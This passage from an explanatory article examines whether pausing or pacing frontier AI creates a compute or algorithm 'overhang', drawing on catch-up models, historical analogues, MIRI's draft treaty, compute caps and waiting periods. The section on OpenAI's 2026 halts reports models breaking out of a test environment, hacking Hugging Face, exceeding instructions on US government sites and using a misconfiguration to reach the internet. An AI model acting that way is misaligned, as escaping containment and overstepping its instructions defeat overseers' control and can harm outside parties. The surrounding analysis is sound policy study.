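| Carlsmith | Mainly a lack of adaptation, with methods limiting the pause | At least a few years | Probably good, but for years rather than decades |
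| Leicht | Knowledge that advanced AI is feasible | No set length, probably in one country | Harmful |

In September 2026, Ben Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* applied the word to business problems that had built up at the leading AI companies because their models were improving so fast. He was responding to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Thompson believed Amodei was sincerely concerned about safety, but pointed out that slower progress would also give the companies time to reduce these overhangs. In Belrose's argument, by contrast, slowing down creates the overhang.

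## Would capabilities catch up after a pause?

Belrose's fear of a sudden jump depends on how much lost ground developers would recover after a pause. In his 2023 post on cruxes, Stein-Perlman compared two simple models. In one, developers resume where they stopped and advance at their old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind where it would have been. In the other, the level that developers could reach keeps rising during the pause, and they catch up to it soon after the rules allow. Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere between the two, but he did not know where.

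The old-rate model fits a pause that also stops the supply of chips, or a technology in which developers learn from each step how to take the next. The catch-up model fits if chips, methods and money keep accumulating during the pause and developers can turn them into capability immediately afterwards. Stein-Perlman gave two reasons to expect less than full catch-up. First, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Second, progress in AI leads to further progress, for example when revenue from a new model pays for more chips, and a pause interrupts this.

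Whether capabilities catch up also matters to a company that pauses alone. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and stops training for three months. If it can catch up to where it would have been without the pause, it regains its full lead soon after restarting. Otherwise, it resumes at its old rate of progress and its lead stays at three months.

### A two-year ban on larger runs

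Suppose governments ban training runs larger than developers can already carry out, then lift the ban after two years. During the ban, developers can still improve their methods, train smaller models and sell access to existing ones. The largest run possible when the ban ends depends mainly on how the supply of chips has changed.

The largest AI data center has recently doubled in size about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If construction continued at this pace, the largest site would be about 11 times as big after two years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, which would make it nearly 12 times as large over the same period.

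If developers' hardware budgets stopped growing, they would gain only from cheaper computing. If computing per dollar grew 49% a year, the same budget would buy 2.2 times as much after two years. If governments also capped chip production, developers would have little more hardware than before.

Without a pause, training compute for leading language models would grow 25-fold in two years at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Each jump can therefore be compared with the time that ordinary growth would take to cover the same distance:

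| What continues during the ban | Possible jump in training compute | Time ordinary growth would need |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of ever larger data centers | About 11-fold | 18 months |
| Only the fall in the price of computing | 2.2-fold | 6 months |
| Neither | Close to none | Close to none |

In the top row, developers recover three quarters of the two years they lost, which is close to Stein-Perlman's catch-up model. The bottom row is his old-rate model. Different growth rates change the sizes of the jumps but not the pattern. If the hardware available for one run grew 4.5-fold a year, roughly the long-run growth rate of training compute, the largest jump would be about 20-fold. If computing per dollar improved by only 35% a year, the middle jump would be 1.8-fold.

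These figures assume that developers were already fully using their largest clusters when the ban began. If governments instead set the limit at the size of the largest known run, the jump could be much bigger. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about thirteen days, so a nine-month run there would use about 20 times as much compute as Grok 4 did. A developer could make that jump once the ban ended, even if no more chips had been produced. The ban would only have preserved a gap that existed before it.

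Better methods could increase effective compute more than chips would. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, two years of algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute by 100. But developers could still use better methods in training runs below the ban's limit. Those models would keep improving, so most of the gain would reach users gradually, leaving little for a sudden jump when the ban ended. Methods that help mainly at large scale are an exception, because developers could not get their full benefit until then.

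A reader of Stein-Perlman's post thought that a limit on compute might produce methods that nobody would otherwise look for. While compute is growing quickly, researchers look for ways to use more of it. If they expected no more for years, they might try riskier ideas for saving it, and some of these might also work in much larger runs. AI capabilities could then end up above their previous trend. Stein-Perlman was skeptical because he could not see why companies would have ignored such valuable methods before. Magic's fiftyfold saving over an open model shows that large efficiency gains are possible, but Magic found it without a ban.

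### How quickly developers could use the hardware

A single training run can use a large number of chips only if they can work together. During the ban, companies would have reason to build data centers for serving customers, but they could spread these over many smaller sites. They would have less reason to build one very large cluster that they could not legally use to train a larger model. The largest data centers take two to three years from planning to use, so if developers started such projects only after the ban ended, training compute would rise over several years. If they knew the end date in advance, they could have the clusters ready by then.

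Even with a finished cluster, a developer has to train the model, correct faults and test the result. Scaling laws can predict a larger model's loss but not every failure in a run on many more chips, so a cautious developer would probably take an intermediate step. For example, it might train a model with 3.3 times the old limit for four months, spend two months studying it, and then train one with 11 times the limit for another four months. This would take ten months, compared with eighteen at the ordinary pace.

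In this rough example, developers would reach the 11-fold level after 34 months with the pause instead of 18 without it, a delay of 16 months. Safety researchers gain two years with models below the limit but lose eight months with models above it. On this count, the pause is harmful only if a month with the stronger models is worth more than three months with the weaker ones.

A less cautious developer might skip the intermediate model and finish in four months. Researchers would then lose 14 months with the stronger models. The pause would be harmful if a month with those models was worth more than about 1.7 months with the weaker ones. The speed of the restart therefore matters as much as the size of the backlog, and competition might push developers to skip the intermediate model.

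### Pauses in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that there was a good historical precedent, meaning a technology with an input like training compute that grew steadily until something external caused a pause. Heninger, his colleague at AI Impacts, searched for one in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* and summarized his answer as "No."

Heninger used AI Impacts' own set of 21 case studies of technological progress, which mostly follow the best performance achieved to date. His other source was the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly give a technology's cost and the quantity produced over time. He searched several hundred graphs for steady growth followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs explained the recovery. He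 also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match to a catch-up after a pause was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War redirected industry to military production. Engines kept improving, and engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly over the next two years. They did not quite reach the old trend before another pause followed.

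Heninger noted that few people had much reason to spend money on the record. The most expensive cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, which is very little compared with spending on AI. If the record had been more valuable, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother. The same reasoning suggests that AI companies, with far more to gain, would use a backlog much sooner after a ban than the car builders used theirs.

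Progress in optical cables looked even more like an overhang on a graph, but the cause was different. Each new generation of cable usually required one important design change. The fourth generation required three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also improved slowly when existing designs ran into diminishing returns, and quickly after physicists invented new ones. In both cases progress slowed because the technology was difficult. These examples support the classical idea that a late insight can cause a jump, but they show little about what happens when a government imposes a pause and then lifts it.

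Prohibition banned alcohol production in the United States from 1920 until the ban was fully lifted in 1933. During those years, American factories became more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol, so producers might have restarted with much cheaper methods. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. He found that people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs fell sharply. This is weak evidence, since taxes and habits also affect how much people drink.

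Battleships between the world wars are a disputed example of catch-up after a pause. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five leading naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to keep new ones under 35,000 tons. A second treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old weight limit. That increase suggests catch-up, but before the 1922 treaty British and Japanese designers had planned ships of nearly 50,000 tons with 18-inch guns, the size the *Yamato* carried. The *Yamato* also took four years to build, so one can argue that navies resumed roughly where their plans had stopped.

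Heninger concluded that AI would probably progress no faster after a ban than before it, though he still thought an overhang was plausible enough to worry about. One of his reasons was that governments rarely lift a ban completely. After the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, scientists adopted strict guidelines, and the rules were still tighter in 2023 than before 1974. He also thought a ban would end the excitement that brings investors and talented people into a new field. Investors might return quickly after the ban, but people who had built careers elsewhere would take longer.

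Heninger used nuclear power to show that people do not usually expect full catch-up. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power argue that relaxing the rules could cut construction costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they expected costs to catch up with the old trend, they would predict that reactors would become a million times cheaper. Nobody predicts this, although he acknowledged that the old trend would probably have ended long ago anyway.

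The search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because a fair test needs a pause with an outside cause, an input that keeps improving during the pause, and an end to the restriction. Of the cases Heninger described, only land speed records and Prohibition come close to meeting all three conditions. Land speed records partly caught up after the pause, but there isn't enough data to tell whether catch-up occurred after Prohibition.

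AI may also differ from most of these technologies because its main input becomes cheaper so quickly. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, a fixed budget would buy about 54 times as much after a ten-year pause. The steel and concrete used in nuclear reactors have not become cheaper nearly as fast. Heninger found something like an overhang only in the land speed record, which was also the only case where a much better input clearly became available. He replied to this objection that chips might improve more slowly if their makers lost an important customer. Racing cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so a halt in record attempts could not affect engine development. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only one for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

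### Would a pause reduce the supply of chips?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay posted in 2024, extends this reply to everything else that AI developers need. Its author argued that during a pause, companies would invest less in chip design, factories, research on methods and tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. A pause that affected only one of these inputs could let the others build up and cause a sharp jump afterwards, but if it slowed them all, developers would face the same obstacles after the pause as before it. Some steps also have to follow others, so much of the backlog might take nearly as long to work through as it would have without a pause.

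The author also thought critics of pausing often left unclear whether they meant that an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less useful. To show harm, a critic must establish that most progress in AI safety comes from studying models close to superhuman ability, and that the rebound would be so fast that researchers would know less when AI reaches a given level than they would have without the pause.

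The essay leaves the first of these open and disputes the second. Suppose AI normally gains one point of capability a year for ten years. With a pause, capability stays at zero for nine years and then rises ten points in the last year. This gives researchers less time with advanced models, but the comparison assumes that AI becomes dangerous only at ten points. If it becomes dangerous at two, the pause delays the danger by about seven years. The comparison also assumes that developers would recover all ten points and that lessons from weaker models still apply to dangerous ones.

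According to the author, people who expect most safety work to happen near the end often also expect that final period to last only a couple of years. If developers take just as long to use up the overhang, researchers lose none of their time with the most advanced models. They lose a serious amount only if developers use up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year, which the author thought unlikely. The ten-month restart in the earlier example would fall within that range, but it would still leave researchers more than half of the usual eighteen months.

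One commenter argued the opposite, using an estimate for a three-year pause. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of chips during the pause, each four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. The commenter also assumed that methods would improve by at least the same factor, which brings the total to 4,096, and that the largest budgets would double every year, which adds another factor of 8. The first training run after the pause could then use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the largest run before it.

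The hardware part of this estimate is much too high. At the 49% annual improvement measured since 2023, computing per dollar would rise only 3.3-fold in three years. At Ho's best guess for methods, the total would still be about 26,000, but almost all of the extra growth would come from better methods. If the pause applied only to large runs, developers could use many of these methods during the pause. The budget growth is also doubtful. The essay questions whether companies would keep raising the amount they were willing to spend on a single run throughout a long pause, when they could not carry one out.

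The two also drew opposite conclusions from the chip shortage of 2023. The essay's author thought it showed that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, so they would probably expand less if their largest customers stopped buying. The commenter answered that physical limits constrain how fast anyone can build things, and that a company with little competition may hold back production to raise its profits. Nvidia had also developed its chips for video games long before AI laboratories became important customers, and people would still need chips to run existing models during a pause.

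Another commenter thought the answer depended on the scope of the pause. The essay's argument would hold if governments stopped nearly all AI research, but if they stopped only the largest training runs, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain, because existing models were already valuable enough to pay for more chips and research. The commenter also thought the limited number of suppliers and experts restricted hardware progress more than changes in demand did. Someone else doubted that a pause would discourage people from entering the field unless it lasted at least five years and the world expected it to continue.

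Conditions in 2026 mostly support the commenters' argument in the case of a two-year ban on large training runs. Demand for TSMC's most advanced production lines was about three times their capacity, so the lines would have stayed full even if customers had canceled half their orders. Laboratories could also have moved chips from training to serving their own customers. The reports of falling chip rents in late November make this less certain, because a ban would have freed more chips just as demand was weakening.

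A longer pause would probably reduce supply much more. New chip factories take so long to build that most of the chips made during a two-year ban would come from factories planned before it began. If the ban led manufacturers to cancel new factories, the shortfall in chips would become noticeable only around the time the ban ended. Lenders might also refuse to finance more data centers if they no longer expected better models to bring in more revenue. The jump at the end would therefore not necessarily keep growing with the length of the pause, although it does in calculations that extend present trends.

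### OpenAI's halts in 2026

Nobody has imposed and then lifted a ban on large training runs, so the closest thing to a direct test is a two-week pause at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement OpenAI published on August 18, says the company paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

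The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Other research and customer product work also continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Fortune (2026).

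OpenAI announced the second halt, a pause in training its latest models, on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different immediate cause, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

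During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, less than a week after the announcement, with tighter security and no internet access. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

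Neither halt lasted long enough for much hardware to accumulate. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises about 6% in two weeks and less than 3% in six days. Even if capabilities fully caught up after such a small gap, the effect would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between one model and the next. OpenAI could also use its chips for other work during the halts, and no manufacturer would change its plans because one customer stopped some of its training for a few weeks.

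OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after the first halt, but the model already existed when the company announced the pause, so its release is not evidence of catch-up either. Later release dates are a poor measure of training progress, because OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior. The first halt stopped reinforcement learning, and the company's published loss curve measures only pretraining, so the curve would not help much in assessing that halt.

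OpenAI also restarted under stricter rules. It estimated in August that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If progress slowed after the halts, this extra computing could be the reason, even if developers can normally catch up after a pause. Scientists similarly resumed their recombinant DNA experiments under new safety rules after the moratorium.

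## Slowdowns designed to leave no backlog

A fixed pause holds AI at one level, and when it ends, developers can use all the chips and methods that have built up. People who took this objection seriously looked for other ways to slow down. Some would let the limit rise steadily, so that developers use new chips and methods as they arrive. Others would restrict research as well as training, or have companies use most of their chips for something other than making AI more capable.

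### A limit that rises every year

An early proposal, from 2023, would let the largest training runs grow by a fixed 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58%, which doubles their size every 18 months. Training compute for leading language models has recently grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. After five years, the largest permitted run would be 10 times as large as at the start, instead of about 3,000 times as large at the recent rate.

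One participant in the discussion of the idea argued that such a limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law. AI training had once used a small share of the world's computing power and was moving toward a much larger one. If the limit rose as fast as computing in general, training would keep its small share and the rest would be a permanent reserve. Anyone who broke the limit could use that reserve to build something far better than the best legal AI. If the limit rose more slowly, the reserve would grow every year.

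By this test, the proposed rate is only just fast enough. If general computing doubles every two years, it grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. The limit would rise 0.05 orders of magnitude a year faster than that, so a hundredfold reserve would take 40 years to use up. If general computing instead grew by 49% a year, the rate measured for computing per dollar since 2023, it would take about 75 years. If companies also spent more on data centers each year, the reserve would grow even as the limit rose.

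Another participant thought it was a mistake to consider only limits that leave no overhang. Dangerous AI might need only slightly more compute than the largest training runs had already used. In that case, a limit that rose fast enough to use up the spare compute would also allow dangerous AI. Keeping rule-breakers from using spare compute might be easier than learning to make AI safe in a very short time.

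The proposal also did not restrict improvements in methods. If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year under the limit and 50-fold without it. On a logarithmic scale, growth would be only about 30% slower under the limit. Developers could use most new methods in permitted runs, so few would pile up unused, but the limit would also not gain much time.

### MIRI's draft treaty

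In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that covers methods as well as chips. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a 500th of that used for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

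To enforce this, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how data centers use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their top speed would need 24 days to perform 10²² FLOP and more than six years to perform 10²⁴.

The treaty's third restriction would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or that undermines the inspections, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues thought this was feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

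The treaty restricts research to prevent a backlog of methods. AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, it can keep improving through the other. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below the treaty's limit within five years. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

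Progress can also come in jumps. They cited an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or two years of ordinary progress. They also worried about a completely different kind of AI that would need far less compute. This is the classical form of the overhang argument, used here as a reason to restrict research.

The treaty does less to prevent a backlog of chips, because factories could keep making them. The new chips would go into monitored data centers and mostly run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that a country that openly left the treaty might therefore build superintelligence before others could intervene. A country with 1% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could repeat Grok 4's training in about four months. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or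 more. The treaty keeps the chips so that people can continue to use AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to prevent a sudden restart.

They would lift the restrictions when certain conditions were met, rather than on a fixed date. Possible conditions include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, and a single internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Lifting the restrictions this way would release the chips in stages. But the treaty could fail because of countries outside it or secret projects run by its members. World leaders might then have to choose between letting a secret project get ahead and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, the stock of chips would be available at once, while publicly known methods would have advanced little since the treaty took effect.

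### What happens when research has less compute

A limit on compute needs a separate limit on research only if researchers can keep finding better methods without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled a case in which they cannot. They measured AI by its time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled every seven months. Their model has two equations:

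Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the methods and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The function *F* turns effective compute into a time horizon. The constant *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. Because improvements get harder to find, researchers need more and more experiments to keep the same rate of progress. After a transition of some months, methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experiment compute.

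If compute for experiments and compute for training grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore make the time horizon double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The theory predicts that time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales forms a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and for 95% after they corrected for inefficient use of compute. They called this evidence limited because it came from only two families and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

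They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model then projects that AI will be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

If the model is right, a limit on all research compute would also keep methods from piling up. If the limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year covered experiments as well as training runs, the time horizon would double about every two years. But the model assumes that the supply of compute limits research and that extra thinking does not help, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. This assumption becomes harder to defend as AI systems do more of the research.

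A later estimate, posted on LessWrong, does include AI researchers. It compares a company whose research compute stays fixed with one whose research compute suddenly drops to a tenth and stays there. The cut applies equally to compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. The median estimate is that takeoff becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

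In the model behind this estimate, capability *K* grows with the computing speed available for training, *T*, and the efficiency of current methods, *S*:

dK/dt = T × S

The company keeps its best model, so its capability does not fall when it loses chips. Its rate of progress drops tenfold at first, then partly recovers because methods go on improving, though more slowly than before. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor *r*, and *β* again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, takeoff eventually slows by this factor:

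slowdown = r^(1/(1 + β)) × 10^(β/(1 + β))

For example, if research effort falls fourfold and *β* is 1, takeoff is about 6.3 times slower. The model treats training as one continuous run, which probably understates the slowdown, because real developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch. On the other hand, the median slowdown was only about fivefold for a cut made two years before AI can fully take over programming.

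By the same equations, a company with fewer chips takes longer to reach a given capability, so it gets there with better methods. If takeoff is six times slower, these methods are about 1.7 times as efficient as the ones it would otherwise have had at that level. When the cut ends and the company gets its old chips back, it at first advances 1.7 times as fast as it would have at that level without the cut. If the number of chips available has grown tenfold in the meantime, it advances 17 times as fast. In this model, a growing stock of chips contributes far more to the rebound than the backlog of methods.

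### Slowing down at the right moment

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), Felipe Calero argued for limits that governments can adjust, rather than a fixed pause. Calero wrote that a slowdown should give people more time in the "critical window", the range of capabilities just before AI becomes seriously dangerous, where preparation does the most good.

Suppose AI gains one level of capability a year and the critical window runs from level 3 to level 5. A one-year pause at level 1 delays the window by a year, but the window still lasts only two years, or less if developers are still catching up when it opens. A limit that halves the pace from level 3 onward extends it to four years.

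Calero would cap the total compute that each company can use for research in a year, with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. An estimate from a single laboratory in a single year suggests that final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so limiting those runs alone would leave most work on new methods untouched. Calero would still limit final runs separately, so that a company could not put its whole allowance into one enormous run.

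Regulators would raise the cap over time, and faster for companies with approved plans for managing the risks. The tax also leaves less of a backlog than a fixed limit would, because companies will pay more tax to do more research as research becomes more valuable. For the same reason, the tax slows research less each year unless the government raises it.

A backlog could still grow if hardware and methods improved faster than the cap rose. Calero pointed out that this matters even if nobody ever lifts the cap. As the forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, more countries and companies can afford it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rules. Several things might reduce the backlog, including a chip shortage or, during a limit of about five years, weaker demand that slows hardware progress. He was unsure how large these effects would be.

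He also listed conditions under which a pause would be better: if the harm might arrive suddenly at some level of capability, perhaps without warning signs; if researchers might learn little more by getting closer to that level; or if they might need so much time that only a complete stop could provide it. MIRI's drafters believed that at least two of these conditions held, because nobody can predict where dangerous capabilities begin and the alignment problem might take decades to solve. The choice between an adjustable limit and a pause depends on whether regulators could recognize the critical window in time to slow down during it.

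### Pacing in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a signer, as saying that most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate." Such a slowdown would build up less of a backlog than a halt, because AI would keep using new chips and methods.

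Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. By 2026, he wrote, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believed one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

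Belrose had objected that a pause would leave safety researchers with models too weak to learn from. If Amodei is right, researchers now have useful models, so a slowdown would hinder their work less than before. Any rapid catch-up afterward would have to do more damage to outweigh the time gained.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, proposed a way to gain such time without shutting down any chips. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Capabilities research includes experimenting on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running the AI systems that help with this work.

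In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share spent on customers from 19% to 51%, and nearly triples safety research to 11%. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They thought this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more lasting.

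Anthropic made a much smaller change. On November 30, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on a second essay by Amodei. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted by LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

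One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would now use the chips for later stages of training. Even if the delay is a real change of plan, it gains little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continued. He thought his model slightly understated this effect.

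The estimate for the 15% cap is more than a hundred times as large, mainly because the cap slows all capabilities research for as long as it lasts, while Anthropic's delay affects a single run. During the delay, researchers keep testing methods with help from existing models, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have used in November. If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, as Calero's figure suggests, six weeks without one loses about four days' worth of research compute, even if the chips sit idle.

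The cap would cut capabilities research in the example from 64% of compute to 15%, a reduction of a little over fourfold. Slower research would also produce weaker AI researchers, which would slow work on the next model. If a tenfold cut makes takeoff six times slower, a cut of this size would make it about three times slower. An intelligence explosion that would have taken six months would take about eighteen, which matches Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay.

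### Waiting before a new model does research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI self-improvement. A company that had finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day wait. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, before companies could use a model for AI research.

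A waiting period can cause a delay longer than the wait itself, because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimated the effects on two milestones, assuming that companies applied the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
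| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached similar results for superintelligence, estimating that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are fairly short because companies keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the takeoff model overestimates how much AI systems speed up research, it also overestimates how much delay a waiting period would cause.

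### What still piles up

None of these designs completely avoids an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost all proposals for slowing AI create one, and they identified what builds up under each. A company that moves chips to its customers can move them back, and one that waits before using a finished model holds a more capable AI in reserve.

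Larsen and colleagues were mainly discussing a proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would still have a reason to look for better pretraining methods but could not fully use them. If somebody stole these methods or the limit ended, very rapid catch-up could follow. They therefore wanted to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Pachocki's proposal would leave a somewhat smaller backlog than a cap on all capabilities, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining.

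Rules that only block unsafe models from release have a similar weakness. Westover (2026) pointed out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a company can keep discovering better algorithms even if it never releases, or even builds, a dangerous model. Someone could then steal those algorithms and use them elsewhere.

The backlog from a waiting period can be no larger than the progress developers make during the wait, which makes it the easiest to measure. If a company drops a 60-day wait, it gains about two months of progress at once. Under a 15% cap, the backlog depends on how long the cap lasts. The company in the example could return to 64% and immediately have more than four times as much compute for research. If it had also doubled its chips in the meantime, it would have more than eight times as much. But customers would lose much of their service,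 so the company would have a commercial reason to move the chips back gradually.

A much larger backlog would build up under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) explains that the two countries would pause software progress in about 2030 but keep adding chips. The world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimated that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

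If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast as without Plan A, so one that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement did not allow them to use, and anyone who broke it could apply these immediately.

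The plan adds chips so that developers can make AI more capable by running large models that reason in readable text. These are probably safer than smaller, more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot read. To deter cheating, each country would be able to destroy the other's data centers. Forethought doubted that leaders would use this power, because they would also lose their own data centers and much of their economy.

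Forethought leaned toward doing the reverse of Plan A, at least at first, by freezing the supply of chips and improving software slowly. Governments that changed their minds could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. But new software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Plan A leaves a large stock of hardware in known places, while Forethought's approach leaves less hardware but more useful secrets to steal. MIRI's treaty would restrict both chips and research, so anyone breaking it in secret would have to make the discoveries as well as find the chips.

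A backlog does not by itself make a slowdown harmful. Larsen and colleagues pointed out that the backlog may never matter if the limits last or governments lift them gradually. According to Forethought, the harm also depends on what would happen without a slowdown. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could add little to that risk. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any such explosion, a plan that added thousands of times more compute could cause the explosion it was meant to avoid.

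### China and other objections

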